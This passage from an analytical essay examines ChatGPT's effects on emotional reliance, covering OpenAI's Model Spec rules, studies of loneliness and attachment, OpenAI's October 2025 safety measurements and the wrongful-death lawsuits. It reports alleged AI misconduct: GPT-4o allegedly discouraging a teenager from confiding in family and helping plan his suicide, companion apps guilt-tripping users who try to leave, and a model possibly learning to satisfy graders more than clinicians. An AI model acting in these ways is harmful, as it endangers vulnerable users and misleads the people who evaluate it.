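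The October 2025 Model Spec includes almost the same question, from a user who isn't sure they like their partner anymore. OpenAI's recommended answer begins with "Only you can decide what's right for you" and includes a question about when things started to change, but no pros and cons. The answer marked as a violation is yes, on the grounds that the relationship must already be over if someone is asking such a question.

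That advice would be terrible even if models were allowed to give verdicts, because it draws a large conclusion from two short sentences. The harder case is a user who has described four years of a relationship in detail, answered the model's questions, and then asked for its honest opinion. OpenAI's text is unclear about whether the model should give one. Under the rule, the model shouldn't overreach by "making decisions for them", and giving an opinion doesn't do that. But OpenAI's stated objection to the bad answer is that it "Answers the question for the user", which suggests that any verdict would be wrong.

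The example is also in a root-level section, on respecting users' ties to other people, so a user apparently can't waive the restriction. Whether to buy a particular stock falls under a developer-level default, which a financial app can change. Going by the labels alone, an app could give firm opinions about a user's savings but not about their relationship with their boyfriend.

There is a good case for ChatGPT not telling a user whether to leave her boyfriend. It gets only her account, often on a bad night, and can't meet him. People tend to describe a quarrel in a way that invites the answer they want, and experiments by Cheng and colleagues showed that a model can do harm by giving that answer. Even a slight bias toward leaving or staying would affect far more couples than one friend's bad advice. The user also has reason to want the decision to be her own, since she has to live with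 it.

The case against withholding an opinion is that it responds to an adult's question with a counseling technique. People often ask friends for opinions without giving up their autonomy, since they can ignore what they hear. Refusing to give an opinion implies that the user can't be trusted with it. The model's choice of questions can also steer her as much as an opinion would, and less openly. Sometimes a list of pros and cons would be grotesque. For example, if the user mentions that her boyfriend has started hitting her, she needs to hear plainly that she is in danger.

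The arguments for caution mostly apply to a quick verdict. They support asking questions first, but they don't show that the model should still refuse once an adult user has answered those questions and wants its opinion. The model could then give a tentative opinion, with its reasons and a reminder that the opinion is based on only one side's account. This would also fit the passage on reflection in the October 2026 Spec, since the user would still make the decision.

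### An outside attempt to measure flourishing

OpenAI chose its own measures of whether people thrive. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) offers an independent alternative. The team, led from the MIT Media Lab, collected 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks, covering areas such as mental health, sense of agency, learning, personal finances and social relationships. Each metric describes something a model does that experts consider good or bad for the user.

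For each metric, the researchers generate scenarios with matched teenage and adult characters. One language model plays the user and talks to the model under test for six turns, and another judges whether the behavior occurred. They tested ten models in 48,540 conversations, or six per metric for each model. The models showed the desirable behaviors in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided the harmful ones in only 53.1%.

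Archiwaranguprok and colleagues found that weak support for users' own learning and agency was common among the models. Scores were lowest in learning and skill development, where models did the helpful thing 45.9% of the time and avoided the harmful thing 16.3% of the time. The gap between the best and worst models was 38.6 percentage points for avoiding harm, compared with 15.9 points for being helpful. These pooled results don't show how ChatGPT itself performed. Model rankings changed with the choice of benchmarks, the age of the simulated users and the weight given to each metric, so a company could probably find a version that favored its own model.

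The automated judge seems reasonably reliable. A majority of the human experts agreed with it in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. The researchers also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.667, which corrects for chance agreement. If chance alone would produce agreement in half the cases, the judge and the experts achieved two-thirds of the remaining possible agreement: (0.833 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.667.

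The metrics may not always capture what is good for people. In learning, the researchers count guiding a student toward a solution as beneficial and completing the task without any teaching as harmful. That is sensible for a fourteen-year-old with algebra homework, but an adult who wants a tax form finished by midnight may not want to learn about depreciation, and a model that insisted on teaching her would be paternalistic. Some of the low score may therefore come from models doing what users asked. The researchers accept that people will dispute such standards, and they ask when affirmation becomes harmful flattery and when trying to sustain engagement becomes manipulative.

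The larger limitation is that the users in these conversations are simulated, so they can't become lonelier or learn to make their own decisions. ImpactBench measures how models behave, and says that this behavior must ultimately be related to validated human outcomes. Six turns are also far too few for the nightly user, who would get through them in the first few minutes of an evening, while any effect on her friendships might take months to appear.

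## Does ChatGPT foster emotional reliance, and what should OpenAI do about it?

Researchers have to follow real users for weeks to learn what happens to people who confide in ChatGPT. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies, an analysis of ordinary ChatGPT use and a randomized trial. Both are relevant to emotional reliance, which is attachment to or dependence on ChatGPT that displaces a person's other relationships, wellbeing or obligations. OpenAI had never studied its users' attachment before, and one researcher described the work to Hill and Valentino-DeVries as "going into the darkness trying to see what you find".

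### A small group of very attached users

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary use by running automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations, so that no person had to read them. Each classifier asks a language model a narrow question, such as whether ChatGPT has just called the user "honey". The researchers compared a random sample of users of ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who had ranked among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

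They then looked closely at about 6,000 power users. Most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. Among the top tenth, emotional content appeared regularly, and for a few people it appeared in more than half of their conversations. Since all 6,000 were exceptionally heavy users, such people are presumably even rarer among ChatGPT users overall.

The team also received 4,076 replies to a pop-up survey. Power users were slightly more likely than others to consider ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority of either group did. Over three months, most power users' emotional use stayed level or declined, but for a small number it rose steadily. The researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT had caused the increase or something had happened in those people's lives, such as a bereavement.

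### What chance decided and what users decided

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that could have settled some of this. The researchers gave participants special ChatGPT accounts to use for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal conversation prompts, practical ones or none. Of the 2,539 people recruited, only 981 finished, or about 109 for each of the nine combinations.

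In March 2025, Fang and colleagues reported that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users after adjusting for how long people had used ChatGPT. This adjustment is a problem because participants chose how long to use it after the random assignment, and the type of account they were assigned may have influenced that choice. The revised abstract of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* instead reports no significant effects from any of the assigned conditions.

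This doesn't rule out small effects. About 327 people with each type of account finished the study. A simple comparison of two groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations (2.8 × √(2/327)). A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread.

People who chose to use ChatGPT more did worse on all four outcomes. They were lonelier, saw less of other people, depended more on the chatbot and had more trouble controlling their use. But this is a correlation, so heavier use may not be the cause. Lonely people may seek out ChatGPT, and a breakup could increase both loneliness and chatting. Fang was wary of anyone concluding that more use necessarily causes harm, according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*.

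On average, participants ended the month less lonely but socializing less. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so ChatGPT may not have caused either change.

### Making a chatbot warmer, or taking it away

A larger British trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), did find that a model's manner affects attachment. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of Llama, Meta's open model, to produce five versions ranging from cold and formal to intensely friendly. They assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

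The friendlier versions raised users' sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points on a 100-point scale compared with the colder ones, and their feeling of being understood by 10. Users initially found the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging, but by the twentieth session that gap had shrunk to 4, while their sadness at parting had grown. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern also found in addiction. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to mental or social health. Attachment peaked with the moderately friendly versions, so a company couldn't avoid the problem just by making its chatbot less gushing.

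This is good evidence that warmth can cause attachment, but not that ChatGPT causes severe attachment. The sessions were short, the model wasn't ChatGPT, and feeling sad when a pleasant conversation ends is much less serious than abandoning one's friends.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or 14 days. A browser extension blocked the main services, and the researchers also checked ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

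Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, which is about the same as moving from the 50th percentile to the 46th. The MIT trial would probably have missed an effect of that size. The 14-day group also saw more people in person and reported more social support, with no significant change in working hours or mood. Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, and the 14-day group reported a greater sense of autonomy.

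Most participants (84%) used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Some said that during the ban they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. So even when nobody treats ChatGPT as a companion, it may reduce human contact by answering questions people would otherwise have asked each other, and a rule against romantic talk would not prevent this.

The result deserves some caution. Participants knew which group they were in, and everyone had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, which the most attached users might well have refused. In the 14-day group, 86% finished, compared with 74% of the others, but correcting for this difference gave similar results. The lasting effect is also hard to explain, because usage records showed no significant difference between the groups after the ban ended.

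Other researchers have found benefits. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomized trial at several universities, loneliness fell faster among students who used a purpose-built wellbeing app than among those who didn't. The researchers suspect this was partly because the app encouraged real-world actions, such as thanking someone. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial with 183 people in which word games were more habit-forming than an AI companion. But a chatbot may help less than even a stranger. 404 Media reported on a two-week trial in which texting a fellow student reduced loneliness by about 9%, while a chatbot reduced it by about 2%, no better than keeping a journal.

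Together, these studies suggest that the average effect on loneliness is small and depends on what the chatbot encourages people to do. They provide much less evidence about the few people whose emotional lives revolve around ChatGPT, who are the main focus of OpenAI's rules.

### Rules that users can't waive

OpenAI's October 2025 *Model Spec* has a root-level rule, "Respect real-world ties", which forbids the model from engaging a user in any relationship that undermines their "capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". In one example, a user is developing romantic feelings for the assistant and asks if that is okay. The recommended answer kindly says that closeness is natural after many meaningful conversations, and that the feelings are okay if they don't harm the user's real relationships or make them withdraw from what matters. In the answer marked as a violation, the model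 claims to feel a special connection too and tells the user not to worry about other people, who could never see the user as it does.

The rule allows a user to have a companion, and even to love it, but the model may not encourage exclusivity or initiate flirtation or undue familiarity. If someone says they feel lonely tonight, the model can offer to talk, but it shouldn't say it wishes it could hold them.

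The rule is hard to apply because it depends on facts the model usually doesn't have. If someone talks to ChatGPT every night but doesn't mention how much time she spends with other people, the model can only avoid making things worse.

Another root-level rule covers self-harm, delusions and mania. The model must not encourage or enable self-harm, and it should respond to indirect signs of danger as well as explicit ones. It should acknowledge what a user feels without endorsing an unfounded belief that could lead to distress. If a user says that newscasters can read their thoughts, the model can gently ask about times when the broadcast didn't match their thoughts. If the user is also becoming distressed, it should suggest talking to a clinician or someone they trust.

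OpenAI's example of mania is openly paternalistic. A user who hasn't slept for two nights feels close to universal truths and wants the cheapest flight to Iceland tomorrow. OpenAI says the model should encourage rest and a conversation with a professional or loved one, and its recommended answer includes no flights. This seems right to cautious readers and libertarians alike only if the signs are as strong as they are here. An excited traveler who just slept badly should get the flight information.

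OpenAI can defend the example because the user can still book a flight elsewhere in a few minutes, whereas the model's help might speed up a decision made during a medical emergency.

The values of human agency and care in the October 2026 revision would both support these rules, but a model has more room to interpret a general value than a prohibition.

### What OpenAI measured in October 2025

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 to handle distress and attachment better, and published its measurements later that month. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That would be about 1.35 million people, based on the figure of more than 900 million weekly users in OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). OpenAI also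 found explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in 0.15% of weekly users and possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07%, though the groups overlap.

These estimates are rough, because even a good detector makes many mistakes when it looks for something rare. Suppose 0.10% of users are heavily attached, and a detector catches nine in ten of them but wrongly flags 0.06% of everyone else. It would flag 0.15% of users, and two in five of those would not be heavily attached. It could also miss people who never put their attachment into words.

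More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped with the update by writing ideal answers, rating the models' answers or advising OpenAI. The company estimates that inadequate answers became 65% to 80% less common across the three areas it studied, which included emotional reliance.

| Method | Earlier model | Result for the October model |
|---|---|---|
| Automated grading of over 1,000 difficult conversations | August version of GPT-5 | 97% of answers complied, up from 50% |
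| Estimate from real ChatGPT traffic | August version of GPT-5 | About 80% fewer inadequate answers |
| Clinicians' ratings of difficult conversations (n = 507) | GPT-4o | 42% fewer undesired answers |

The clinicians found a much smaller improvement than the automated grader did. The grader's scores rose from 50% to 97%, which means that failures fell by 94% from the August model. The clinicians found a 42% drop from GPT-4o. One would expect that drop to be the larger of the two, since OpenAI had already described the August model as better than GPT-4o at avoiding unhealthy reliance. The clinicians and the grader may have assessed different conversations. The model may also have learned to meet OpenAI's written criteria better than it learned to satisfy clinicians, since OpenAI used those criteria both to train the model and to track its progress. The clinicians agreed with each other only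 71% to 77% of the time, so no score could reflect a settled professional view.

OpenAI chose difficult test conversations, so a 3% failure rate on them doesn't mean 3% of ordinary answers fail. The larger limit is that OpenAI grades only what the model writes. In one of its examples, a user says they prefer talking to AI over real people. The model replies that it wants to add to the good things the user gets from people, not replace them, and asks what makes these conversations easier. The user might call a friend, or find the answer so understanding that they stay for another two hours. The reply gets the same grade either way. To learn which happens more often, OpenAI would have to follow consenting users, as Zhao and colleagues did, but for months rather than weeks.

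OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models, and in February 2026 it announced new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. OpenAI has also worked on recognizing risks that only become clear over time, but that work focuses on self-harm and harm to others. Emotional reliance also builds gradually, so it would be a natural addition to that work.

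### The lawsuits

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a San Francisco court in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it. They also allege that GPT-4o discouraged him from turning to his family, helped him plan his death and offered to draft a suicide note. They argue that this was predictable because OpenAI designed the product to foster dependence and rushed it to market.

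In an amended complaint that October, the Raines also alleged that OpenAI had weakened its safeguards before Adam's death. They cited the instruction that ChatGPT never change or quit a conversation about mental health, and objected that this instruction kept a suicidal boy talking to a chatbot.

OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 response. It argued that Adam had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use, including by getting around its safeguards. The last argument is the weakest morally, whatever its legal merits, because safeguards for suicidal teenagers have to work even when those teenagers try to get around them. OpenAI had acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most*, published the day the Raines sued, that its systems had sometimes failed in sensitive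 situations and that it needed stronger safeguards in long conversations.

Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025. Four concerned suicides, and in the other three, surviving users alleged that ChatGPT had fed delusions or caused other psychological harm. In December, the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself, alleged that ChatGPT had reinforced his paranoid beliefs about her.

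By late February 2026, a court had coordinated a number of the mental health cases into one California proceeding, and the plaintiffs' lawyers had said they would file more. OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgment, saying that initial filings often leave out relevant facts. That request is partly fair, because the complaints contain one side's selection from very long chat histories. Proving that ChatGPT caused a death is also much harder than proving that it gave a terrible answer, but an answer can be indefensible even if nobody can show that a better one would have saved a life.

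### GPT-4o and the case for keeping a companion

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users protested, some because they had lost a useful tool and others because they felt they had lost a friend. Altman promised the next day to restore it for paying subscribers, and OpenAI soon did. But that autumn, OpenAI began rerouting sensitive conversations to safer models, so a subscriber who had chosen GPT-4o might get a different model when she was most upset.

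OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates demand for the model, because free users couldn't choose it.

Altman has made many of the arguments for letting adults keep such a companion. He wrote in August 2025 that many people use ChatGPT as a kind of therapist or life coach, that this can be really good for them, and that OpenAI should treat adults like adults. Users who campaigned for GPT-4o went further, arguing that they knew what it was and that it helped them. For some people, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is having nobody to talk to. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) analyzed discussions in which many people described turning to AI when the support around them felt insufficient. Adults are also free to devote themselves to a difficult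 spouse, a religious order or their pets without first having to show that it will benefit them. Taking a companion away also hurts the people who rely on it most.

Matthew Bergman of the Social Media Victims Law Center, one of the lawyers behind the November lawsuits, makes the opposing case. He argues that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to blur the line between tool and companion in order to increase engagement and market share. Unlike a difficult spouse, a company can test personalities on millions of people to find out which one keeps them coming back. Kirk and colleagues add that companies often train models on people's early preferences, which overstate how much people will enjoy a relationship-seeking model later. Some companies have gone much further than OpenAI. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit in which five of six major companion apps used manipulative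 tactics, such as guilt, when users tried to say goodbye.

OpenAI could accept much of both Bergman's and Altman's arguments, because Bergman's is strongest against the company's conduct and Altman's is strongest in defense of the user's choice. It could let adults keep a warm companion without selecting models for how often people return to them. It could also give users months of notice before retiring a model they are attached to, and tell them whenever it switches them to a different model.

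In February 2026, OpenAI said it would soon let adult users name a trusted contact, whom it could notify if the user seemed to need more support. This respects autonomy better than most safeguards because users decide in advance, while they are well, whom OpenAI should notify. However, it may help the people at greatest risk the least, since someone who confides only in ChatGPT may have nobody to name.
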